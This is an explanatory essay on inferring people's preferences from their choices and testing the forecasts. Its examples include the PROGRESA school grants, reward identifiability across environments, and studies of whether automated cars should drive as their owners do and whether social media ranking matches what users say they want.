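A model of this kind describes each way of travelling by features such as cost and travel time, because choices made before the trains ran cannot show whether people like the trains themselves. The analyst infers the weight people give each feature from their choices among the existing options, then calculates the value of the new option from its planned fares and timetable. The forecast fails if people care about some aspect of the trains that the features leave out.

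The error of only 0.1 points for BART was partly luck, since the same model's prediction was 4 points too low for driving alone and nearly 3 points too high for the bus. A plain softmax model would tend to overpredict bus use here because it assumes that a new option takes the same proportion of travellers from every existing one, whereas a train probably attracts more bus passengers than drivers. But even a four-point error for BART would have been less than half the error in the official forecast.

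### Learning the effect of a grant from children's wages

Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin had a better test, because the Mexican government had randomised the policy change. Its PROGRESA programme, which began in 1997, paid poor rural families whose children attended at least 85% of school days. In late 1998 the monthly payments ranged from 70 pesos in the third grade to 225 for boys and 255 for girls in the ninth. With a smaller food payment, they came to about a quarter of an average family's income. The government chose 320 villages at random to start in 1998 and kept 186 others out for about two more years.

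Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, tried to predict the effect of the payments without using any data from families who were receiving them. The figures below come from this working paper, whose journal version is Wolpin and Todd (2006), *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*. They fitted their model to data from 1,362 households in the control villages and, from before payments began, 1,949 households in the other villages. None of these households grew crops for sale.

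In the model, a couple decides each year whether to have another child. For each child between 6 and 15, they also choose between school and home, with paid work as a third option from age 12. The reward, which economists call utility, depends on the family's consumption, the number of children, their schooling and their time at home. The couple plans ahead until the woman is 59. The model also includes three hidden types of household with different tastes and incomes.

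School was free, so the data contained no families who faced different prices for it. Todd and Wolpin's solution was to use the wage that a child gives up by going to school. In their simplest illustration, a family makes one decision about one child and sends her to school if

α + ε ≥ w − b

Here α is what her schooling is worth to the family in pesos, ε is a random influence that the analyst cannot see, w is the wage she could earn, and b is the grant, which is zero before the programme. If ε has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the probability that she attends is

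1 − F((w − b − α)/σ)

where F is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula contains only the difference w − b, so a grant of 3,000 pesos has the same effect as a wage that is 3,000 pesos lower.

Suppose α is 6,000 pesos a year and σ is 3,000. About 16% of children attend school where the wage is 9,000 pesos, and half attend where it is 6,000. An analyst who has observed both places can predict that a grant of 3,000 pesos would raise attendance in the higher-wage place from 16% to 50%, even though she has never seen a grant.

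The full model works on the same principle. To predict the effect of PROGRESA, Todd and Wolpin added the payment for each child at school to the family's income and solved the couple's planning problem again. They had chosen the exact form of the reward partly by how well it fitted the original data, and they point out that this common practice in their field makes a good fit to the same data weak evidence for the model. They did not use data from after the payments began to make that choice.

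### What happened when the payments began

Nearly all children aged 6 to 11 already attended school, so the real test of the predictions was with older children. The experiment gives three estimates of the effect, depending on whether one compares attendance in the subsidised villages with attendance in the control villages, with attendance in the same villages a year earlier, or with both. The predicted effects also form a range, because Todd and Wolpin calculated them for three groups of families not yet receiving payments.

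| Children | Actual attendance with payments | Predicted attendance | Measured effect, in points | Predicted effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls 12–15 | 74.4% | 74.9% | 7.9 to 11.5 | 6.4 to 10.1 |
| Boys 12–15 | 76.3% | 77.1% | 3.1 to 6.8 | 7.7 to 10.8 |
| Girls 12–15, behind in school | 71.4% | 72.3% | 12.7 to 14.5 | 8.2 to 10.7 |
| Boys 12–15, behind in school | 71.6% | 72.9% | 4.0 to 7.4 | 10.6 to 11.8 |
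| Girls 13–15, behind but finished primary | 51.5% | 58.7% | 7.1 to 21.2 | 16.2 to 25.9 |
| Boys 13–15, behind but finished primary | 58.3% | 66.7% | 0.8 to 5.7 | 13.7 to 19.0 |

The model forecast attendance very well for girls aged 12 to 15. Its error was 0.5 points, whereas assuming no change from the previous year would have given an error of 11.5 points.

For boys of the same age, the predicted attendance was also within a percentage point of the truth, but the predicted effect of the payments was too large. In the model, the payments raised these boys' attendance by about 12 points, from 65% to 77%. The experiment suggests that their attendance would have been between 69.5% and 73.2% without payments, and that the payments added between 3 and 7 points. The model underestimated attendance without payments and overestimated the effect of the payments, and these errors almost cancelled,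 so checking only the final attendance figure would not have revealed either one.

The experiment is not precise enough to settle how wrong the boys' forecast was. The comparison between villages uses 262 subsidised boys and 182 others. If each boy counts as an independent observation, the measured effect of 3.8 points is compatible with a true effect anywhere from about −4 to 12 points. Todd and Wolpin also note that in the full PROGRESA sample, which includes families with land, the effect was about as large for boys as for girls. The imprecision also makes the girls' result less impressive, because a forecast several points higher or lower would have agreed with the experiment too.

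The model's best forecast was for girls, but there is another reason to be cautious about it. The model overpredicted working girls' wages by 28% on average, compared with 10% for boys. It uses wages in place of a price for schooling, so errors elsewhere in the model may have offset the error in girls' wages.

The test also covered only one payment schedule, and only its first year. When Todd and Wolpin started the simulation from each couple's wedding instead of from the family's current situation, the model underpredicted older children's attendance without payments by 6 to 10 percentage points. They also simulated other programmes, including double payments and a bonus of 30,000 pesos for finishing ninth grade. They predicted that an unconditional 5,000 pesos a year would add about a fifth as much schooling as PROGRESA at nine times the cost. These forecasts may be right, but the experiment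 tested none of them, and it gives the least support to forecasts for programmes that differ most from the actual payments.

An inferred reward is easier to judge when its predictions can be compared with those of a model that uses no reward. This wasn't possible in Mexico, because the data had no differences in the price of schooling from which a purely statistical model could estimate its effect. Todd and Wolpin describe two earlier studies that made the comparison. In one, a firm offered its older workers a bonus to retire in 1982, and a model that inferred their preferences from earlier data predicted the departures better than a statistical model did. The other study forecast young men's later careers, and the preference model did better than the statistical model for white-collar jobs but worse for blue-collar ones. A version of the preference model in which the men did not look ahead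 gave forecasts that were not credible, so this kind of test can also expose a wrong assumption about how far ahead people plan.

### Whether a grant works like a lower wage

The forecast depends on families responding to an extra peso of grant as they would to a one-peso cut in the child's wage. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010), in *Education Choices in Mexico*, tested this assumption using the same experiment. They fitted their model to both the subsidised and the control villages and gave the grant and the wage separate weights. They doubted the assumption because money may be worth more or less to a family depending on whether the child is at school.

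They found that the grant raised enrolment much more than an equal cut in the child's wage would have. Their explanation may be right, but the effect may also have been larger because the programme paid the grant to mothers, or because families took a government payment for schooling as a sign that schooling mattered.

If families give more weight to the grant than to the wage, a model that treats the two alike should predict too small an effect. Todd and Wolpin's model instead predicted roughly the right effect for girls and too large an effect for boys. The two studies model families differently, so they are only loosely comparable, but this mismatch is more evidence that some errors in Todd and Wolpin's model offset others.

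Attanasio and colleagues also found that the programme raised children's wages in the subsidised areas, because fewer children were looking for work. Todd and Wolpin's main forecasts hold wages fixed. When they simulated a 25% rise in children's wages alongside the payments, the long-run gain in schooling shrank to 85% of the original figure for girls and 69% for boys. A forecast can therefore be wrong even with the right reward if the analyst doesn't foresee how wages and other conditions will respond to the policy.

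Todd and Wolpin kept the subsidised families out of the fit so they could test their model on them, but they had to assume that grants and wages were interchangeable. Attanasio and colleagues, using the same data, checked that assumption by including the subsidised families in the fit, which left none to test the model on. With enough villages, a researcher could partly do both by fitting the model to half of the subsidised villages and predicting behaviour in the rest, though this would still test the model only on the payments that PROGRESA made.

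### Forecasts that every equivalent reward shares

A successful forecast may not show which of several rewards is right when they all fit the observed behaviour equally well. Suppose a family is deciding whether a child should start her last year of secondary school. Keeping her at work is worth 0. The school year is worth *a* in itself, graduating is worth *g*, and she has an 80% chance of passing. If the family doesn't discount the future, school is worth *a* + 0.8*g*. Families like this one choose school 73% of the time, which under the softmax rule means *a* + 0.8*g* = 1.

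Perhaps they like having the child in school (a = 1, g = 0), or perhaps they care only about the certificate (a = 0, g = 1.25). The table shows what each reward predicts after various changes.

| Change | Families who like school | Families who want the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% |
| A grant worth 0.5 for attending | 82% | 82% |
| A bonus worth 0.5 for graduating | 80% | 80% |
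| The chance of passing falls to 40% | 73% | 62% |
| The school year becomes twice as rewarding | 88% | 73% |

The economists Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues have studied which forecasts are the same under all equivalent rewards. The main cases follow from potential shaping. Two equivalent rewards differ by a shaping term, and they still differ by that term after a public policy adds the same known amount to both. So if the policy doesn't change where actions lead, both rewards give the same predicted response. This also holds for a law that removes an option, such as a ban on child labour, just as it held for a closed road.

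The equivalence fails if a change alters where actions lead, as when the driver's two roads swapped destinations. It also fails if a change multiplies part of the reward, because the analyst then needs to know how large that part was originally.

PROGRESA's grant is close to the first kind of change. It added a known sum of money to one option, and in Todd and Wolpin's fitted model the reward is nearly proportional to consumption. The experiment therefore tested how much a peso matters to families and how much their choices vary for other reasons. Even a very accurate forecast could hardly have shown whether parents wanted the schooling or the certificate. A reform of school examinations would have tested that better.

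A stable mistake also persists under the new conditions. Suppose parents value graduation at 2.5 but wrongly believe that the chance of passing is 40% when it is really 80%. They act as if school were worth 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. An analyst who assumes that the parents know the true chance and care only about the certificate infers a value of 1.25. He correctly predicts that the grant will raise attendance to 82%, even though his value for graduation is half the true one. His error would show only if something corrected the parents' belief, because attendance would then rise to 88% while he would predict no change.

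### What a second environment adds

If the chance of passing is 80% in one region and 40% in another, and families in both want the same things, the analyst has two equations instead of one. Attendance of 73% in the first region means that a + 0.8g = 1, and attendance of 62% in the second means that a + 0.4g = 0.5. The only solution is a = 0 and g = 1.25, so these families want the certificate. The analyst can then predict 68% attendance in a third region where the chance of passing is 60%.

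Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this, and Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a condition that a computer can check. Under the softmax rule, the reward must satisfy

r(s,a) = σ log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ Σ p₁(s′|s,a) V₁(s′)

in the first environment, and the same equation with subscript 2 in the second. The choice probabilities, transitions and discount factors are known, while the values V₁ and V₂ are not. If the reward is the same in both environments, the two right-hand sides are equal for every state and action.

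For a town with 100 junctions and three exits at each, this gives 300 equations for 200 unknown values. If the second environment is identical to the first, only 100 of the equations are independent, and 100 numbers remain undetermined, as they were with a single environment. At most 199 equations can be independent, which leaves one number undetermined, because adding the same constant to every reward never changes anyone's choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that the environments determine the reward up to this constant exactly when the number of independent equations reaches its maximum of one less than twice the number of states.

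Some ambiguities about a person's reward remain no matter how many environments we observe her in. If part of the situation changes regardless of what she does, her behaviour never fully determines the reward. For example, a commuter may love sunshine, but we cannot infer this from her choices because none of them affects the weather. Rolland and colleagues point out that variables like this are common in economics, where they include customer demand and stock market movements.

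This ambiguity is harmless if the new environment doesn't let her choose the weather either. The analyst can predict her route to work without knowing how she feels about sunshine, but can't predict whether she would move to a sunnier city. Rolland and colleagues give a separate, weaker condition for transfer. When that condition holds, any reward that explains the behaviour in two environments also gives the best policy in a third, even if the reward remains partly undetermined.

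All of these results assume that the reward stays the same across environments. If the two regions differ in how much families value education, the analyst will solve the equations and get a wrong answer. Randomisation helps by making the groups similar before the policy change, but it doesn't prevent the change itself from altering what people want.

### Choosing where to watch

Real choice probabilities come with errors, and these distort the estimate of g more when the environments are similar. In the school example, suppose the analyst's estimate of the difference in value between the two regions is off by 0.1. Her estimate of g is then off by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, if the pass rates are 80% and 40%, but by 0.1/0.05, or 2, if they are 80% and 75%, which is more than g itself.

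*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for choosing the environments. For each available environment, the method calculates how much the best policy there would change if a given part of the reward changed. The more a part affects the policy, the easier it is to learn from behaviour in that environment, and a part with no effect can't be learned there at all. The method picks the environment that reveals most about the parts estimated least well so far. The calculation needs a rough estimate of the reward, so the method starts by going through all the environments in turn.

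The researchers tested it on simulated demonstrators who followed the softmax rule exactly. In one test, the method could choose among 100 random mazes with the same rewards but different walls. A version that skipped the opening round needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as 100 demonstrations spread evenly over the mazes. When all the environments gave the same information about the reward, choosing among them made no difference.

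The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In such a maze, the simulated demonstrator moves at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same. A person might give up or keep trying the walls, so this approach may not work with human demonstrators.

Villin and colleagues also prove a limit on how well a learned reward can do in an environment not on the list. More demonstrations reduce one part of the error but not the other, which comes from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals. An analyst with data only from regions with an 80% pass rate has this second problem in any region with a different rate. In a test on 1,000 new environments, the worst loss of reward was 0.14 when the method chose among varied environments (0.13 without the opening round), 0.20 with an even spread, and 0.24 when it learned from a single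 environment.

An experimenter can rarely change people's circumstances as freely as she can rearrange a maze, but she can choose which naturally occurring changes to study. As with mazes, the more useful changes are those that would affect behaviour differently under the rewards she is trying to distinguish.

### New bus routes in Shenzhen

None of the IRL studies of drivers, pilots or doctors described so far fitted a reward before a real change in incentives or public policy and then checked its forecast afterwards, though others may have. The road-crossing and overtaking games came closest by holding back some maps and traffic scenarios for testing, but their rules and points stayed the same.

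In *Data-Driven Inverse Learning of Passenger Preferences in Urban Public Transits*, Wu, Ding and colleagues applied maximum entropy IRL to smart-card records from Shenzhen's buses and underground trains. They treated all passengers who travelled between the same two small areas at the same time of day as one demonstrator. The reward had four features: the fare, the travel time, the time left before work started at nine, and the number of transfers still to come. They write that the reward will let planners predict how passengers would respond to a new bus route or underground line. They had much of the data needed to test this, but they measured only how closely the fitted policy matched trips that passengers had already made.

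The transfer feature would have made it difficult to forecast the effect of a new route. Wu and colleagues calculated it from the average number of routes that passengers went on to use, which depends on the existing network. A new line would change that number, so the forecast would apply the old weights to an out-of-date feature. The feature also already includes information about later travel, which may be why the model fitted best with a discount factor near zero. The researchers instead concluded that passengers hardly look ahead.

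The study could have tested its transfer claim on a real change to the bus network. Its records run from 1 October to 31 December 2014, and Shenzhen opened three new bus routes on 26 December. M441 and M446 soon had more passengers than seats at times, while far fewer people took M444. The researchers present these figures in their introduction as evidence that planners need to understand passengers' preferences. They could have fitted the reward to the trips before 26 December and tried to predict which of the three routes would be unpopular. The records cover only six days of the new service, which is a short time for passengers to discover it, so a wrong prediction would have been hard to interpret. But a correct one would have been better evidence for the transfer claim than any fit to the old routes.

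## Automated cars: whether people want to be driven as they drive

When a machine acts on an inferred reward, an analyst can ask the person whose behaviour it was inferred from whether they like the result. In an endorsement test for automated cars, the analyst infers a reward from a driver's demonstrations, has a car choose the behaviour that scores highest under that reward, and asks the driver whether they approve of the ride.

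Researchers who personalise automated cars often don't test whether people want to be driven as they drive. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, note that earlier work usually assumed they do, and measured how closely a model copied someone's manual driving. The assumption is still common. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), for example, write in *STAGE* that users would expect an automated car's style to closely resemble their own habit. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive My Way*, report that their system drives in a way recognisable as each driver's own style, but a driver may recognise her style and still dislike being driven that way.

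### Fifteen students and their own recordings

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested the assumption on 15 students. Their stationary simulator consisted of a projection screen and a table with a steering wheel and pedals. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile course with 14 tasks, such as merging on to an expressway. In a later session, the students were passengers while the simulated car performed four test tasks, built from six of the original tasks, in four styles each. One style replayed the student's own driving, and another replayed a different student's. The other two were an aggressive and a defensive style that the researchers had recorded.

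The students did not know that any of the rides was their own. In a pilot, some people had recognised their driving from quirks of the simulator's steering and brakes, so the researchers adjusted the controls, reduced the side-to-side wobble, changed the scenery and shuffled the order of the tasks and styles.

They gave each driving style a defensiveness score by putting features such as the gap to the car ahead, the braking distance at junctions and the speed of turns on a common scale and averaging them. Thirteen of the 15 students scored between the aggressive and the defensive car.

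On average, the rides that students rated highest for everyday use were more defensive than their own driving (p = 0.012). Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four tasks, which suggests that the other six rated their own driving highest, alone or tied, on every task. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value implies, because the test treated each student's choices on the four tasks as separate observations. The difference was significant on only two tasks. On one of the others, several students had left more room than the defensive car did, and the average preferred style was more aggressive than the students' own.

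Depending on the task, 80% to 93% of the students preferred the ride they thought was most like their own driving, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which ride that was. Random guesses among four rides would be wrong 75% of the time, so the students had some idea of how they drove, but not a very accurate one. One student complained that the car left more room than they would have, although it was replaying that student's own driving.

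Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. However, the students rated preference and similarity in the same interview, so those who enjoyed a ride may have assumed it resembled their own driving.

The study challenges an assumption behind the use of IRL in personalised cars, but it did not test IRL, because the car replayed recorded driving rather than optimising an inferred reward. The two methods can produce very different rides. Suppose a driver aims for a two-second gap but drifts between one and three seconds. A replay reproduces the drift. A softmax fit could treat the drift as noise around a best gap of two seconds, and a car that maximised the resulting reward would hold two seconds throughout. The driver might dislike the replay but approve of the optimised ride. The optimised car could also do something the driver never did, like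 the simulated drivers that crashed on German motorways.

### How many people prefer their own style

Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, used a more realistic simulator, with a full car cabin on a moving platform. Thirty-two people completed the study, and ten others left with motion sickness. The participants steered along a winding rural road while the researchers secretly recorded them. The car controlled its own speed throughout, so the replays differed only in steering and position in the lane. The participants then rated four styles out of ten:

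| Ride | Comfort | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Passive (gentle in curves, moves away from oncoming trucks) | 8.40 | 8.34 |
| Always in the centre of the lane | 7.92 | 7.94 |
| Replay of the participant's own driving | 7.06 | 6.96 |
| Sporty | 5.80 | 5.73 |

The difference in comfort between the passive style and the replay is fairly large, at about two thirds of a standard deviation. Ratings of the replay also varied more from person to person than those of the passive style, and Haselberger and colleagues conclude that only some people prefer a car that mirrors them. Only 18% of participants clearly recognised their own replay. Half had never used a driving simulator, so some replays may have reproduced clumsy steering that their drivers would not have wanted.

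Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023), in *MAVERIC*, came closer to an endorsement test, because their car generated its own driving in new traffic. They trained a neural network on driving data from 30 people to describe a driver's style with three numbers, and to predict speed, following distance and lane changes from those numbers. The method imitates behaviour and does not infer a reward. They then recorded 24 new people driving on a simulated highway, estimated each person's style, and had the car drive them in an imitation of that style, a more cautious style and a more aggressive one.

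More than a quarter of the 24 participants preferred the cautious version to the mimicking one, and more than a fifth preferred the aggressive version. Of all 24, 62.5% found the cautious version at least as competent as the mimicking one, and 37.5% found the aggressive version more comfortable than the mimicking one. More conscientious people tended to favour caution, while self-described fast drivers tended to rate the aggressive version more highly relative to the mimicking one. Making every car more cautious than its owner would therefore not suit everyone. These correlations come from many comparisons on a small sample, and Schrum and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

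Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023), in *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics on Driving Style*, asked 42 Mercedes-Benz employees to drive one way on a motorway near Stuttgart as usual and to drive back as they would want an automated car to drive. On a scale from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive), they averaged 0.38 on the way out and 0.36 on the way back, a difference that chance could easily explain. They later rode as passengers in a car that scored about 0.18. A safety driver supervised it, but the researchers presented it as automated. Twenty-six of the 42 chose its style as their favourite or one of their favourites.

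Many participants therefore liked a style that was much more defensive than the average one they had demonstrated on request. This agrees with Basu and colleagues' warning that people may be unable to demonstrate how they want to be driven. But similarity also mattered, since the 23 participants who drove much like the car found it more comfortable than the 19 who drove more aggressively did (2.26 against 1.83 on a scale from −3 to 3).

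People can also adjust the car's driving style directly instead of demonstrating it. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Shah, Weber and Luedtke let 14 people do this in a simulator. The participants often chose lower speeds, smoother acceleration and larger gaps than in their own driving.

In *Driving Like Yourself*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted a simulated car to individual drivers and asked 50 people to compare it with the unadapted version. On the two test routes, 76% and 72% preferred the adapted car. But the adaptation also raised the car's overall driving score from 58 to 70, so people may have preferred it because it drove better, not because it drove like them. On the researchers' own measure, the adapted cars had a similarity of 0.68 to their drivers, about the same as the average similarity between two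 different drivers. Offering people a car adapted to somebody else would have shown whether the match to their own driving mattered. Dong and colleagues also tried an IRL version, which had the lowest similarity of the five methods they compared, but did not include it in the preference study.

The participants in several of these studies were students or employees of car companies, who may not represent other drivers. Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026) studied 144 people in automated cars in real traffic, and write in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction* that earlier research often over-represented technology enthusiasts. The studies still suggest that many people want a more cautious ride than their own driving, and that a substantial minority do not. None of the studies described here asked people to judge, without labels, a car that optimised their own inferred reward,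 though others may have.

### Why someone might reject her own reward

If a driver dislikes riding in a car that optimises her inferred reward, the reward may be wrong. For example, a model with no feature for wet roads will average her wet and dry driving, so the car will go too fast in the rain. The analyst could discover this without asking her, because the model would also mispredict her held-out driving in the rain.

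A reward can correctly describe a driver's preferences among the options in the data and still produce bad driving when a car optimises it. Suppose the model allowed only gaps of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds to the car ahead, and the driver chose them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. Under the softmax rule, each extra half second lowers the reward by 1, so a straight line fits the data perfectly. But a car that uses this line to choose among all possible gaps will pick the smallest one its controller permits, perhaps half a second, which would terrify the driver.

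She may also want different things as a passenger. A driver knows when she is about to brake, while a passenger has to trust that the car will. Basu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people prefer lower speeds when they are not in control. If her preferences change in this way, the reward could correctly describe what she wants when she drives but not what she wants when the car drives her.

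Another possibility is that her driving falls short of what she values. She may believe in two-second gaps but follow at one second out of habit. Occasional lapses have little effect on the fit if some gaps are too short and others too long, but a constant habit becomes part of the inferred reward, and a car that optimises that reward will tailgate.

A passenger may judge the ride poorly. Basu and colleagues' longest tasks lasted about four minutes in each style, and their simulator did not move, which may have made speed harder to judge. A cautious car loses only seconds in four minutes. But if it adds three minutes to each trip to and from work, the passenger loses 24 hours over 240 working days, and someone who preferred it in the laboratory might change her mind.

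### A blind comparison

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving each participant four unlabelled rides in random order, through the same simulated traffic:

- a replay of her own demonstration
- a car that optimises her own inferred reward
- a car that optimises the inferred reward of another person with a similar defensiveness score
- a standard defensive car that uses nobody's data

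Participants would choose between pairs of rides and could brake or take over at any time, so the researchers would record their behaviour as well as their opinions. If a participant rejected a ride, the researchers could use the replay and the car with her own reward to narrow down the reason, then check that reason in a follow-up test.

| Explanation | Her replay | Her inferred reward | Follow-up result that would support it |
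|---|---|---|---|
| The reward is wrong | Liked | Disliked | It predicts her held-out driving badly |
| The optimum lies outside the data | Liked | Disliked | She likes the ride once the car may choose only manoeuvres close to her own |
| She wants something else as a passenger | Disliked | Disliked | Asked to drive as she thinks she should, she drives as before |
| Her driving falls short of her values | Disliked | Liked if her lapses were random, disliked if they were constant | Asked to drive as she thinks she should, she drives differently |
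| She judged too short a ride | Either | Either | Her ratings change over weeks of daily rides |

Asking a driver to drive as she thinks she should is different from asking people how they want a car to drive, as Vasile and colleagues did in Stuttgart. The test is imperfect because she may lack the skill to drive as she would like, or she may drive the way she thinks the researchers want. Several explanations can also be true of the same person.

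Comparing a car that uses the participant's own inferred reward with a standard car tests whether personalisation is worth the effort, and comparing it with one that uses another person's reward tests whether her approval depends on anything personal. Matching the two people on defensiveness matters because otherwise the participant might choose her own reward only because it was more cautious. Basu and colleagues included a replay of another student's driving but did not report how often people preferred it.

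Such a comparison needs more than 15 people. If participants had no real preference between their own reward and another person's, 12 or more out of 15 would still choose their own about 2% of the time. With 40 participants, 27 or more would do so about as often. A study of 15 people could therefore detect only a very strong preference, with around 80% choosing their own reward, while a study of 40 could detect a preference of around 68%.

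### What approval would show

If most participants preferred their own inferred reward in the blind comparison, that would be good evidence that the resulting behaviour suits them, but weaker evidence about the reward itself. The driver at the junction would get the same ride whether the car optimised a liking for the highway or for the harbour, so she would have no reason to prefer either reward until the roads changed in a way that made the rides differ.

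Approval without blinding is harder to interpret. If people like a ride more when they believe it reflects their own style, a manufacturer could raise approval just by telling customers that the car has learned from them. Schwager and colleagues' study has a version of this problem. In a Porsche simulator, 43 people used an assistance system that controlled the car's speed, and corrected it with the pedals or a lever. An adaptive version then learned from these corrections, which have the advantage of showing what people want while the car is driving. Thirty-four people were more satisfied with the adaptive version, and six were less satisfied. But everyone tried it second, and the researchers had told them that the systems adjusted to their preferences, so practice and expectation may explain some of the improvement.

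People can also disapprove for reasons unrelated to the driving. Several participants in Schwager and colleagues' study preferred the adaptive version's speeds but rated the original system higher overall, mainly because the adaptive one did not explain what it was doing.

Approval may also grow with experience. In the Stuttgart study, average trust in automated driving rose from 3.47 to 3.64 out of 5 after a single trip, and the researchers found no sign that the rise depended on how closely the car matched the participant's own style. Haselberger and colleagues suggest that people may come to accept more aggressive driving as they learn to trust the technology. So if an owner approves of how her car drives after a year, the reward may have been right from the start, or she may have got used to the car's driving.

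A participant also can't object to something that never happens during her rides. Suppose 40 people each took four rides with their own inferred reward, and the rewards made the car do something dangerous once in every 1,000 rides. There would be an 85% chance that it never happened in the 160 rides. Researchers can stage rare events in a simulator, such as a child running into the road, but only the ones they think of.

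## Social media users: comparing inferred rewards with what people say they want

Publishers and social networks keep extensive records of what people read and click, but they rarely ask whether people are glad they did. An analyst could therefore infer a reward that predicts users' behavior well for years without learning whether users agree that it reflects what they want.

### Readers who pay and readers who wait

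In *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) inferred rewards from 15 months of reading and payment records on a platform that publishes fiction in episodes. After each episode, readers either continue, which may mean paying or waiting for free access, or give up on the story. The researchers used an extended version of Fu and colleagues' adversarial IRL, with neural networks that took in the chapters' text. Two groups, which they call "Pay & Read" and "Wait & Read", did most of the reading and made nearly all of the purchases.

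To remove the ambiguity from potential shaping, Lee and colleagues used leaving as the anchor action and fixed its reward at zero at every point in the story. They also set the shaping function h to zero after the reader leaves. Shaping would change the reward for leaving at point s by γ × 0 − h(s), or −h(s). Since that reward must stay at zero, h must be zero everywhere, which leaves only one possible reward.

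Rawat and Rust consider this a credible way to separate present from future rewards. But suppose a reader can only read on or leave, and leaving has a reward of −1 after a cliffhanger, because it is unpleasant, and 0 elsewhere. The model must set the reward for leaving to 0 everywhere, so its estimate of the reward for reading the next episode is 1 too high. With a discount factor of 0.9, its estimate for the episode that ended on the cliffhanger is also 0.9 too low. The model still predicts her choices perfectly, but its rewards represent her wish to end the suspense as enjoyment of the next episode.

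The method also needs a known discount factor, according to *AIRL-Het*, the documentation for econirl, a software package that implements the method. Its developers tested the method on simulated readers whose rewards they knew. The largest regret (the true reward lost by acting on the recovered one) was 0.015 when they changed the reward for an action and 0.007 when they removed an action, but 0.119 when they changed where actions lead. The data on real readers are proprietary, according to econirl's *Serialized-Content Example*, so other researchers can't easily repeat the fit.

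Lee and colleagues then used the model to predict the effects of different pricing. They found that free access can help readers who are willing to pay get through weaker episodes, and these readers then buy more. The platform would therefore earn more by charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving the weaker ones free. Making waits longer or shorter could also encourage readers to pay.

These predictions are simulations, and neither the study's abstract nor Rawat and Rust's account of it mentions checking them against what readers did after a real price change or what they said about the stories. In *Pay Now or Wait to Unlock?*, Lee, Kumar and Sudhir studied a US fiction platform that shortened the wait for free episodes across 10,000 series with over a million users. Shorter waits increased reading, and moderate cuts could raise revenue, but drastic cuts could reduce paid reading.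 If both studies used the same platform, a reward fitted to data from before the change could have been tested on what readers did afterwards.

Shortening the wait would be a good test of the transfer claim because it changes what an action leads to. A change in price alone, like the school grant in Mexico, could not distinguish between equivalent rewards. Neither test would show whether a reader who finished six episodes at two in the morning was glad she did.

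### What Twitter showed people and what they wanted to see

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked users of Twitter (now X) directly what they wanted. Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, sharing or lingering on a tweet for two minutes. The algorithm predicts actions without inferring a reward that explains them, so it isn't IRL. But ranking by engagement also uses behaviour as evidence of what people value, since it treats a reply as a sign that the user wants more of the same.

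The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm chose for each person and hid them from view. For comparison, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, what emotions its author expressed and how the tweet made them feel. If they considered it political, they also said whether it was hostile to the other side and how it changed their view of each side.

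The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| User wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Author is hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | not asked | −0.17 |

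Users rated whether they wanted to see each tweet as −1 (no), 0 (indifferent) or 1 (yes), so a standard deviation can't exceed one point. The overall gain of 0.06 standard deviations is therefore equivalent to at most six tweets in every hundred moving up one step, for instance from "indifferent" to "yes". For political tweets, the loss is equivalent to at most 18 in every hundred moving down one step. Twitter's own experiments, which Milli and colleagues cite, had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. But it barely increased how much people wanted the tweets they saw, and it chose political tweets that they wanted less.

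The comparison with recent tweets matters because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets even without an algorithm. The comparison doesn't fully remove the algorithm's influence, since people often follow accounts it has shown them. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and they judged tweets from a single moment rather than weeks of use.

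Milli and colleagues also ranked each participant's roughly 20 tweets by how much the person said they wanted to see them, and kept the top ten. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the ones the engagement algorithm chose, but most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and there were fewer tweets from political opponents. A feed can therefore match people's stated wishes more closely while showing them less that challenges their views. The researchers had only these 20 or so tweets to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a platform with millions of posts might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome.

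### How a longer session can be worth less

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to explain how people's use of a platform can fail to reflect how much they benefit from it. The platform in the model has the sole goal of making its users happy, but it measures their happiness by how long they stay.

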